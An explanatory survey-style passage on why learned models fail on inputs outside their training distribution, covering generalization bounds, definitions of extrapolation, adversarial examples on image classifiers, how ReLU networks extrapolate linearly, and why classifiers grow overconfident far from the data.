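# Why learned models fail off the data distribution, and how this relates to adversarial examples

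## Training data, off-distribution inputs and adversarial examples

Machine learning builds a function from examples. To make a program that tells cats from dogs, engineers collect labelled photographs, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters of a flexible function, now usually a neural network, until its outputs agree with the labels. The resulting function, called the model, accepts any input of the right format, including inputs unlike any of the training examples. It is often wrong on those inputs, sometimes with a very high score for the wrong answer. In 2013 researchers described another kind of failure. Almost any photograph that a network classifies correctly can be altered so that the network gets it wrong, even though it looks identical to the human eye. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Both failures might occur because the training examples fix the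 function's values where there are examples and leave them open elsewhere, but researchers still dispute whether this explains adversarial examples.

### What a good fit guarantees

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the theory with papayas. A newcomer to an island wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya will taste good, and has a sample of papayas already tasted. Behind the sample stand a probability distribution D, which governs what papayas turn up in the market, and a correct labelling f. The newcomer knows neither. D is the training distribution. The true error of a classifier h is the probability that h mislabels a fresh draw from D:

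L_D(h) = P[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

Computing this requires knowing D and f, so the training algorithm instead uses the share of training examples that h gets wrong. Neural networks use a smoother measure, the average loss, where the loss is a number that grows as the output for an example gets worse. Choosing the function with the lowest average over the training examples is called empirical risk minimisation.

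A low average on the sample is not worth much by itself. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a classifier that memorises the tasted papayas and calls every other papaya bad. Its training error is zero, and on an island where half the papayas are tasty its true error is one half. The cure is to restrict the candidates before looking at the data. Any such restriction is an inductive bias, the general term for whatever makes a learner prefer one function over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose the candidates form a finite set H and one of them is correct. Then

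m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε

independent examples are enough for the following guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that makes no mistake on the sample has a true error of at most ε. (This ε is an error rate. Further down the same letter stands for the size of a perturbation, as is usual in both literatures.) With a million candidates and both δ and ε at 1%, 1,843 examples will do.

The proof shows why the guarantee covers only error on inputs drawn from D. A candidate whose true error exceeds ε has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of making no mistakes on m examples. Summing that chance over all the bad candidates gives the bound. The sample therefore rules out a bad function only if it includes an input on which the function errs, and the sample's inputs come from D. *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (2013) states that the standard results all assume training and test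 data from the same distribution. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) extends this assumption to the inputs the model receives in use.

A classifier can be wrong at every point in a region of input space to which D gives probability zero and still have a true error of zero. If D gives the region a probability of one in a million, errors throughout it add at most one in a million to the true error. Collecting more data from D does not help much, and neither does a held-out test set, since that also comes from D.

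### Three ways of being outside the data

"Outside the data" can mean several things, which a two-dimensional example can distinguish. Suppose 1,000 training points lie on the upper half of a circle of radius 1 around the origin. They are spread evenly along a left arc and a right arc, separated by a gap that extends 30 degrees on either side of the top.

The density of a distribution at a point is the probability per unit of length, area or volume there. The support is the region where the distribution has non-zero density, here the two arcs. The convex hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A rubber band stretched around the points would enclose it. The data manifold is the low-dimensional surface on or near which the data lie. Here it is the whole half circle, including the gap, and it is one-dimensional because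 the angle alone fixes a position on it.

| Point | In the support? | In the convex hull of the training points? | On the data manifold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh draw, between two neighbours on the left arc | yes | no | yes |
| The top of the half circle, (0, 1) | no | no | yes |
| A point below the gap, (0, 0.5) | no | yes | no |
| A point far above, (0, 2) | no | no | no |

The table correctly lists the fresh draw as outside the hull. A circle bulges outwards, so a new point on the arc lies just beyond the straight line joining its neighbours, by less than a millionth of the radius. It is still a very easy input, and the guarantee fully covers it. The point below the gap is inside the hull but far from every training example.

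Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training data. They argue that, with many dimensions, practically every new sample falls outside the hull, even when the data lie on a one-dimensional curve, and conclude that the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model will perform. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) instead defines extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, uses "hyperpolation" for prediction off the flat subspace that contains the data. The half circle does not fit into any flat subspace smaller than the plane, so to apply the term there he would need his looser definition, in which hyperpolation means leaving a curved manifold at right angles.

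From here on, extrapolation means prediction outside the support, and an off-distribution input is one from a region where the training distribution has little or no density. If even very faint Gaussian noise were added to the points on the half circle, every point of the plane would have some density, so strictly speaking nothing would be outside the support. But the density at (0, 2) would be so small that no sample of realistic size would include a point near it. This is why the definition includes regions of little density.

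For real data, the manifold is a hypothesis. Ord gives the example of the positions of all mobile phones, written as three coordinates. The points fill no volume because nearly all lie on the surface of the Earth. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and almost any list chosen at random looks like static. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the dimension of the photographs in a single class of such images at about 10 by one method and about 20 by another. The data do not vary in directions at right angles to the manifold. These are called off-manifold directions, and their number is the codimension, which is 1 for the half circle and about 3,050 for the small photographs. Nobody can write down the manifold of cat pictures, so whether a particular image lies on it can only be estimated.

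### Adversarial examples

Let p(c | x) be the probability that a classifier outputs for class c on input x, and let c* be the true class of x. A perturbation δ turns x into an adversarial example if

- the class with the largest p(c | x + δ) is not c*,
- the size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, is at most ε, and
- the true class of x + δ is still c*.

Salvatore and colleagues' formal definition sets conditions only on the prediction and the size of the perturbation. It accounts for the true label indirectly, because the size limit ε has to be small enough that no person would relabel the picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify this by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react to differences that small. Some authors require only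 that the prediction change, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes that definition from one that requires the input to land in the classifier's error region. The two definitions give different results when a perturbation moves an input across a true class boundary, because the prediction should then change.

Researchers measure the size of δ in several ways. The L2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one number. For the 32-by-32 images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a common limit is an L∞ norm of 8/255, or about 0.03. An attacker may shift all 3,072 values by that amount, which gives an L2 norm of 1.74. Switching one value from 0 to 1 gives a smaller L2 norm of 1, but its L∞ norm is also 1, about 32 times the limit. L∞ attacks therefore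 tend to look like a faint haze over the whole picture.

Finding δ takes the same calculus as training. In training, the algorithm computes how the loss changes with each parameter and moves the parameters to lower it. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and moves the pixels to raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues do this in one step, the fast gradient sign method:

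δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J),

where J is the loss and ∇ₓ J its gradient with respect to the input. Every pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction hurts. With ε at 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, this changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, takes many small steps and after each one pulls the result back within the permitted distance.

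Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried. Because no search covers every permitted perturbation, this figure is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against a perfect attacker. One standard network in the study by Salvatore and colleagues scored 94.78% on ordinary test images and 0% under attack.

### The discovery in 2013

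People were deceiving classifiers well before that. Serban and colleagues trace the first publication to 2004, when Dalvi and others got spam past linear filters by editing the messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the idea of a minimal change, and the name "adversarial examples", in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the fragility independently in the same year, according to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation of smallest L2 length that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label to a given image. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a whole series of their altered photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion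 of 0.0065.

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. It classified none of the adversarial digits correctly, at a distortion of about 0.06. The perturbations also caused errors in other networks. The researchers split the training digits into halves and trained separate networks on each. Perturbations made for a network trained on one half, scaled up to a size of 0.1, caused a 43% error rate in a network trained on the other half, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

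These results puzzled Szegedy and colleagues because the networks did well on test data. The two findings are compatible because true error is an average over D, and adversarial examples may have almost no probability under D. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs might occupy low-probability "pockets" that are nevertheless close to every test case, just as there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the analogy doesn't explain why training should produce such an odd function.

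### The hypothesis and its rivals

One hypothesis is that adversarial examples succeed because they enter regions where training never constrained the model. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early version when they compared trained classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on naturally occurring data but fails at points of low probability. The idea is not very controversial for inputs far from the data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes confident errors there to the network continuing to apply the same operation in space "the data never constrained". The claim is much bolder for an image that differs imperceptibly from a training photograph.

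The hypothesis claims that adversarial examples lie where the training distribution has little density, and that the model errs there for lack of data. Evidence for the first claim would not establish the second. Random static also almost always moves a photograph off a surface of about 20 dimensions, yet it is mostly harmless. In one of the small digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues, noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the training digits, while perturbations found by search, with an average size of 0.058, caused errors on all of them. An explanation based on missing data would have to account for why a few directions away from the photograph are so much worse than the rest. The convex hull of the training data is not useful for stating the hypothesis, because correctly classified test images also lie outside it.

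There are serious alternatives to the off-manifold account. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves think the primary cause is that networks respond too linearly, so thousands of tiny changes to an input add up. Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to decision boundaries that tilt until they pass close to the data. Some researchers hold that models rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Others hold that errors near every input are unavoidable in high dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues, who review these accounts before adding their own, find no consensus. They also think the off-manifold account cannot be the full explanation, because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold in 2019.

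## What the data leave undetermined and how networks fill it in

Training examples don't determine a function's values outside the region they cover. If a function f fits every training example on the interval from −π to π, then f(x) + c · max(0, x − π) fits them equally well, because the added term is zero on the whole interval. At x = 2π the two functions differ by cπ, and c can be any number. Infinitely many functions therefore agree on the training region but differ by arbitrarily large amounts outside it. Ordinary networks can compute the added term. A ReLU network consists of units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant, and max(0, x − π) is one such unit.

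### Sine or polynomial?

Insisting on smooth functions would exclude that particular rival, which has a kink at π, but plenty of smooth rivals remain. The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of the sine function is

T(x) = x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

The polynomial stays within about 0.007 of sin(x) between −π and π. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 11.9 at 2π and about 796 at 3π.

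Exact values at enough points would still separate the two, because 0.007 is not zero. Noise makes this much harder. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a limit that applies to every method of choosing between two such candidates. Let g be the root-mean-square gap between the candidates over the training distribution, n the number of examples, and σ the standard deviation of the noise in their outputs. In the less favourable of the two cases, the method chooses correctly with probability at most

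Φ(√n · g / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the sine and its polynomial, g is about 0.0014 if the inputs spread evenly over the interval. With 1,000 examples and noise of 0.1, no method can promise to be right more than 59% of the time, and tossing a coin gives 50%. The limit does not reach 95% until about 52,000 examples. It applies equally to training loss, to held-out loss and to cross-validation (repeatedly setting aside part of the data and testing on it), as long as all the data come from the interval.

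Aguilar and colleagues based their experiment on this pair and added no noise, so the limit did not constrain anything there, as they acknowledge. Their network had five hidden layers of 256 units with the S-shaped tanh activation. They trained it on the sine function from −π to π and tested it from π to 3π. Their error measure divides the average error by the average size of the true function, so a model that always outputs zero scores 100%. The table also includes SINDy, a method that looks for a formula with few terms, and TimesFM, a pretrained model for forecasting time series. All four rows use sine data.

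| Model and its input | Error from −π to π | Error from π to 3π if the truth is the sine | The same if the truth is the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh network, x | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Tanh network, sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| SINDy, x | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 42.5% |
| TimesFM, x | not measured | 8.9% | 99.8% |

The network in the second row has an easy task, since the right answer is one of its two inputs. It has the same error on the training interval as the network in the first row, so an engineer could not have chosen between them from measurements on that interval. The change of input also means that no test input is off-distribution any more, because as x runs from π to 3π, the pair (sin x, cos x) goes round the same circle as it did in training.

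The other results show where a preference for one continuation can come from. SINDy fitted a polynomial to sine data. When Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM values of the polynomial, its forecast still came within 9.5% of the sine, presumably because waves are common in its pretraining data. The plain tanh network followed neither function, and its scores were almost the same whichever of the two it had trained on.

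In 300 trials on sine data, cross-validation correctly picked the periodic inputs 81.3% of the time and picked polynomials in the other 56 trials. Holding back a strip of data just past the edge of the training interval gave the right choice every time, because the candidates' predictions have already begun to diverge there. This method requires data from outside the training interval.

Two networks with the same design can also make different predictions. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained 100 small ReLU networks, differing only in random seed, on two kinds of example, input 0 with label 0 and input 1 with label 1. All of the networks were right at 0 and 1, but each behaved differently in between. The best prediction p(y | x) equals p(x, y) / p(x), which is undefined there because the training density p(x) is zero.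 Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs spread the data into the gap and made the networks much more alike.

### Why the convex hull does not mark where models fail

The networks were unreliable on inputs between 0 and 1, even though those inputs lie inside the convex hull of the training data. Inputs that lie outside the hull and cause no trouble are far more common. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun claim that practically every new sample falls outside the hull, based partly on a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi. If N points are drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, the probability that one more point lands in their hull goes to zero as d grows, provided N stays below 2^(d/2)/d. That limit is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions, and a number with about 460 digits for the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour photograph.

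The convex hull of N points in a d-dimensional ball fills at most N/2^d of the ball's volume. If x lies in the hull, at least one of the N points, p, reaches at least as far as x in the direction of x, so x lies in the ball whose diameter is the line from the centre to p. There are N such balls, one for each point, and together they cover the hull. Each has at most half the radius of the original ball, and so at most 1/2^d of its volume. In 100 dimensions, the hull of a trillion points fills less than one part in 10^18 of the ball.

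This means that the sample must contain far more than 2^(d/2)/d points before a new point has a real chance of landing inside its convex hull. A threshold near 2^(d/2) applies to a different event, in which none of the N points lies in the hull of the others. *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018) studies that event. Balestriero and colleagues also wrongly state the converse, that the new point almost surely lands inside once N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) cites a proof by Pivovarov that a hull needs roughly d^(d/2) points to fill a ball. The error doesn't weaken their argument, since the correct figure makes landing inside even rarer.

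Balestriero and colleagues also measured real data, since photographs are not uniform draws from a ball. They used ResNet-18, a network already trained on the ImageNet image collection, to turn each image into 512 numbers. They kept 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers, chosen at random, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | 10 numbers kept | 20 numbers kept | 30 numbers kept |
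|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The share declined in the same way with raw pixels, and it was negligible well before the full number of dimensions was reached. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, used every pixel and found that all the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 lie outside the convex hull of their training sets. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, compared with an average distance of 4,838 between two training images. Ordinary networks still label well over 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

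Whether a point lies inside the hull depends on the coordinates. On the half circle described earlier, a new point lies outside the hull in the plane, but its angle lies between the angles of its neighbours. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, changed the coordinates in trained classifiers by training a second network to compress the activity of the 128-unit last hidden layer to a few numbers and restore it. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and in those coordinates nearly all test images fell inside the hull. Yousefzadeh also looked inside a trained network and found every test image outside the hull, but the two findings are compatible because he used the layer's own 64 coordinates.

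Even in the compressed coordinates, hull membership was a poor predictor of errors, and distance to the nearest training example was a much better one. With 16 coordinates, about half of the test images were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare them with the half outside. Models misclassified images far from any training example more often, even inside the hull, and usually classified images near one correctly, even outside it. The exception was the weakest type of model, a plain fully connected network on CIFAR-10, for which some distance measures did not show this pattern. These results are a reason to define extrapolation by the support and density of the training distribution.

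### What ReLU networks do beyond the data

Where the training examples don't determine the output, it depends on the network's inductive bias, and much is known about this bias for ReLU networks. A hidden unit computes max(0, w·x + b), with weights w and a constant b. If the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction v, it equals tv at distance t, and the unit's weighted sum is t(w·v) + b. This sum changes sign at most once as t grows, and after that the unit either outputs zero or rises along a straight line. Once the last unit has switched, the network's output is a straight line in t.

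Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out how fast this happens. Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer and squared loss in what theorists call the neural tangent kernel regime. The hidden layer is infinitely wide, the initial weights are random with a certain scaling, and gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps. Under these assumptions training produces the same function as kernel regression, an older method that is much easier to analyse. The theorem is that

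[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β,

where β is a constant slope that depends on the training data and the direction, and the difference from β shrinks at the rate O(1/t), that is, at least in proportion to 1/t. The rate makes sense in terms of the switching units. An infinitely wide layer always has some units left to switch, but a unit that switches only beyond distance t must have a w·v smaller in size than |b|/t, and the share of such units falls as 1/t.

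No real network is infinitely wide, so much of the evidence here comes from experiments. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions that ordinary trained networks made outside the training range. The R² of the fit, where 1 means a perfect line, was always above 0.99, even when they varied the depth, width, learning rate and batch size. The predictions became linear almost immediately past the data. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, extended the theorem to deeper fully connected networks.

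A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate a target function only if the function is nearly straight along every ray from the origin. In tests by Xu and colleagues, networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable training settings, they did extrapolate the sum of absolute values, |x₁| + |x₂| + …, which has kinks but is straight along each ray.

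Networks can also extrapolate linear targets wrongly. The theorem for linear targets says that the network converges to the correct function everywhere as the number of examples grows, if the support of the training distribution contains a connected region that meets every direction from the origin, as a cube around the origin does. If the examples are hand-picked, 2d are enough, consisting of d perpendicular inputs and their negatives. Ordinary linear regression through the origin needs only d, because its slope must be the same on both sides of the origin, whereas a ReLU network's slope can differ. When Xu and colleagues restricted some input coordinates to positive values, or held one coordinate constant, errors outside the data were much larger. A coordinate that never varies in training is the simplest case of an off-manifold direction. Xu and colleagues give the everyday example of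 a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing and the condition fails.

*Exactness at Inference* reaches much the same conclusion from the geometry of the network alone. A ReLU network divides input space into convex regions and applies one affine map, W·x + b, inside each. It can follow a curve only if the borders between regions are well placed, and it learns where to place them from the training examples. In one test, networks with 12 hidden units fitted x² from 5, 10, 25 and 150 points. The number of borders in use rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the borders were better placed. Beyond the last example, adding another border would not reduce the training loss. The outermost regions are therefore unbounded, and the network applies the last affine map all the way out. A network trained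 on x² from −3 to 3 continues on the right as roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the target is 36, and the gap widens as x increases.

This account needs no assumption about width, but it guarantees a straight line only far enough along the ray, because the random initial weights can put a border well outside the data. The results of Xu and colleagues are stronger in this respect, since they cover the region just past the data. The error grows without bound only in networks that have unbounded output and no normalisation layers to keep activations in range. In a classifier, the straight line is a logit, the raw score for a class, and the classifier's confidence can grow with it along the ray.

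Networks with other activations continue differently outside the training range. For the same x² task, *Exactness at Inference* describes a network of sigmoid units, which are bounded in both directions, that levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Of 15 networks trained with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers, 14 grew without limit on both sides. A single GELU unit levels off on one side, but these networks contained some units that grow as x increases and others that grow as x decreases. One of the 14 returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the target is 40,000.

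Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target function, as with tanh units for a tanh target, cosine units for a cosine, and squaring units for a quadratic. But a matching activation was not always enough. The tanh networks also needed a wide enough training range. Squaring units worked in a network with one hidden layer but not in a deeper one, because stacking such layers produces higher powers.

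Wu and colleagues studied networks that multiply the outputs of their units together and proved that these can follow polynomials instead of straight lines beyond the training data. They also state that a second-degree network recovers any quadratic exactly if the training inputs include the d unit vectors and their negatives. This cannot be true in general, because in two dimensions x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₁x₂ have the same value at all four of those inputs, and data with no other inputs cannot distinguish them.

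Domingos (2020) introduced a formula that connects these continuations to the training examples. It applies to any differentiable model trained by gradient descent in very small steps. The output at an input x equals the output before training plus a weighted sum over the examples. An example's weight depends on how far the model was from fitting it, and on how closely the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters at x aligns with the same gradient at the example. If the gradient at x stays perpendicular to those at all the examples, training never changes the output at x. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to the randomised training methods used in practice. It links failures of extrapolation to inputs that need gradient directions missing from the training data. An input can be far from the examples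 in input space and still have a gradient that aligns with theirs, which may partly explain why models handle some distant inputs well.

### When extrapolation succeeds

*Exactness at Inference* gives two conditions for success. The model must be able to represent the target exactly, and the data must show which representable function is the right one. A ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval that includes zero extrapolates with essentially no error, because |x| has two straight pieces and the data show both. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the data cover only three, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

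Most functions of interest are nonlinear, so designers have to put the nonlinear part outside the learned network. Xu and colleagues show this with graph networks, which run a small ordinary network on each neighbour of a node and then combine the results. To find shortest paths, the classical Bellman–Ford algorithm repeats one step: it sets the distance to node u to the minimum, over its neighbours v, of the distance to v plus the length of the edge from v to u. If the architecture takes the minimum itself, the small network only has to learn to add two numbers, a linear function that extends correctly to longer edges and bigger graphs. If the architecture sums over neighbours, as most graph networks do, the small network has to imitate the minimum, which it can do only within the training range. In the experiments, this choice mattered much more on new kinds of graphs than on graphs like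 those in training.

Even networks with the right architecture needed sufficiently varied training data. When a related task was to find the largest number of connections that any node in a graph has, these networks did worse after training on cycles or ladders, in which nearly all nodes have the same number of connections.

The inputs can also supply the nonlinear part of the target function. For bodies moving under gravity, Xu and colleagues computed the gravitational term for each pair of bodies in advance and supplied it as a feature. The feature added no information beyond the masses and positions, but networks given it extrapolated better to unseen masses and distances.

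Kepler's third law gives a similar case with real measurements. A planet's orbital period depends on powers of its distance from the star and of the star's mass, so the logarithm of the period is linear in the logarithms of distance and mass. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 known planets that orbit within half the distance between the Earth and the Sun, and tested them on 481 planets farther out. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8% on the outer planets and came close to the exponents in Kepler's law. An ordinary neural network trained on the raw numbers had an error of 6.9% on the inner planets and 79.0% on the outer ones. The same kind of network trained on the logarithms still had an error of 60.9% on the outer planets. Features that make a relationship linear are of limited use if the model does not extrapolate linearly.

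Nobody has a formula like Kepler's for images, but sometimes people know what varies. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and tested it on a fourth, which stains its samples differently. The probability that the network ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one was about 0.998 for the training hospitals and 0.754 for the new one. Converting all images to a common stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, raised the score for the new hospital to 0.984. Standardising the colour channels of each image worked as well, at 0.987, so the physics was not essential. Randomly changing the colours lowered the score.

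Giving a network partly correct structure can make its predictions outside the training region worse than giving it none. Aguilar and colleagues built a periodic target with four interacting coordinates. With raw inputs, the error outside the training region was 0.353. When they supplied the correct periodic features for only some coordinates, it rose to between 0.503 and 0.599. In another test, they set the frequency of the features 10% too low. Compared with the correct frequency, this slightly lowered the error inside the training region, from 0.008 to 0.004, but made the error outside about 30 times higher.

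A symmetry that the designer knows about is safer to build in. Müller and colleagues point out that a translation-invariant model behaves predictably on shifted inputs, even when the shift takes them out of the support. *Exactness at Inference* adds that this protection extends only along the directions in which the symmetry acts. Exact rotation invariance, for example, does not help when the lighting changes.

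Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, use a weaker kind of structure. They write a new input x as a training input x′ plus a difference Δ, choosing x′ so that a similar difference also occurs between two training inputs. Both parts are familiar and only the combination is new. They prove that prediction works if the training data cover enough of the other combinations and the target has the form f(Δ)·g(x′), the inner product of two short vectors. The sine function has this form with vectors of length 2, since sin(x′ + Δ) = sin x′ cos Δ + cos x′ sin Δ. Its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial needs vectors of length 10. A limit on vector length would therefore favour the sine over the polynomial, but the designer again has to set that limit.

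Adding known equations to the training loss does not by itself ensure good extrapolation. Physics-informed neural networks are trained this way, and *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that they also extrapolate poorly beyond the training domain.

Very smooth targets are a more favourable case, because exact values on any interval determine an analytic function (one that equals its own Taylor series near every point) wherever it extends. But small errors grow quickly outside the interval. A polynomial of degree 9 that stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 can reach about 27 at x = 1.1 and 70,226 at x = 2. For degree n, the largest possible value at a distance ω from the centre is about half of ζⁿ, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1).

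*Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) uses the same ζ in a condition for stable extrapolation. The paper covers analytic functions of very many variables that become smoother in the later ones, as is common for the solutions of physical equations. If the function is smooth enough for the size of the larger box, the error falls steadily throughout that box as the number of training examples grows, even when the test inputs are all outside the support. Standard bounds are more pessimistic because they add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions, which more training data do not reduce. The theorems apply to polynomials and to networks designed to imitate them. In the paper's experiments, an ordinary fully connected network that predicted the weight of an aircraft wing also kept improving outside its training range as the data grew, though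 more slowly than inside.

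## How confident networks are far from the data

Far outside the training data, the logits of a ReLU classifier follow straight lines. The classifier turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class k the probability

exp(f_k) / [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)],

where f_1 to f_K are the logits of the K classes. Only the differences between logits affect the result. Two lines with different slopes move apart without limit, so a classifier should become more and more certain as its input moves away from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every direction. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, measured the reverse on real images and text, where predictions usually became more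 cautious as the inputs became less like the training data. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of off-distribution input.

### Scaling an input until the network is certain

In a three-step proof, Hein and colleagues multiply an input x by a growing factor α, so that αx moves away from the origin along a ray.

1. The ray ends up in a single one of the network's affine regions. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and the ray cannot leave a region and return to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
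2. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is a list of weights and a_k a constant. Let k be the class with the largest v_k·x. Its lead over another class l is α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l), which grows in proportion to α, whatever the constants are.
3. The confidence equals 1 / (1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes. Every term of S goes to zero, so the confidence goes to 1.

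Suppose there are two classes, and one logit's lead over the other starts at zero and grows by 0.1 for each unit of distance. Confidence is 73% after 10 units, 99% after 46 and 99.9% after about 70. With 1,000 classes, all equally far behind the leader, reaching 99.9% takes about 138 units. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant T, which here only makes these distances T times longer. The winning class is the one whose logit rises fastest in the last region, and the data may have no examples of that class in that direction.

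The proof covers convolutional and residual networks as well as fully connected ones. It requires that no two classes have the same weights v in the last region, and Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition. The condition fails, for example, if every unit in some hidden layer outputs zero throughout a region, because all the weights v are then zero there and the network outputs constants. This is unlikely in a wide layer. If each of 20 units had a one-half probability of outputting zero, independently of the others, all 20 would do so about once in a million cases.

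Radial basis function networks do the opposite far from the data. Their logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training examples x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ w_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²).

Far from every example all the bumps are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each class gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculate how far is far enough. Each probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

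r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln[A / ln(1 + Kε)],

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough. The training examples constrain neither kind of network out there, so the difference in confidence comes from the architecture.

A model that contains a ReLU network can still be cautious far from the data. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting the responses of single cells, restates a theorem about one type of model, NatPN. NatPN computes features with a ReLU network and uses a probability density over those features to judge how much evidence supports a prediction. As the input moves out along almost any ray, the features eventually move off in a straight line too, provided the weights in the last region are linearly independent. The density falls to zero along that line, and the evidence falls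 with it.

The theorem assumes an unbounded input space, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so most rays leave the box of valid images long before the limit matters. Hein and colleagues tested how much this protects a classifier. They took images of uniform random noise and found the smallest factor by which each had to be multiplied to bring the confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then cut all values above 1 back to 1, which made the images valid again. At a factor of 8.1, this sets about 88% of the pixel values to full brightness. The networks still gave more than 95% confidence to 98.7% of these images for MNIST and 99.9% for CIFAR-10.

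Other inputs, such as time, have no natural limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to forecasts that take time as an input. On synthetic and real data, the limiting behaviour was already present a few years beyond the observed time points.

### Drift towards a constant prediction

Kang and colleagues propose that a network's predictions on high-dimensional inputs tend to move towards the optimal constant solution as the inputs become less like the training data. This solution is the single output that minimises the training loss if the network ignores its input. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the class frequencies in the training data, so if there are ten equally common classes, each gets 10%. With squared error, it is the average label.

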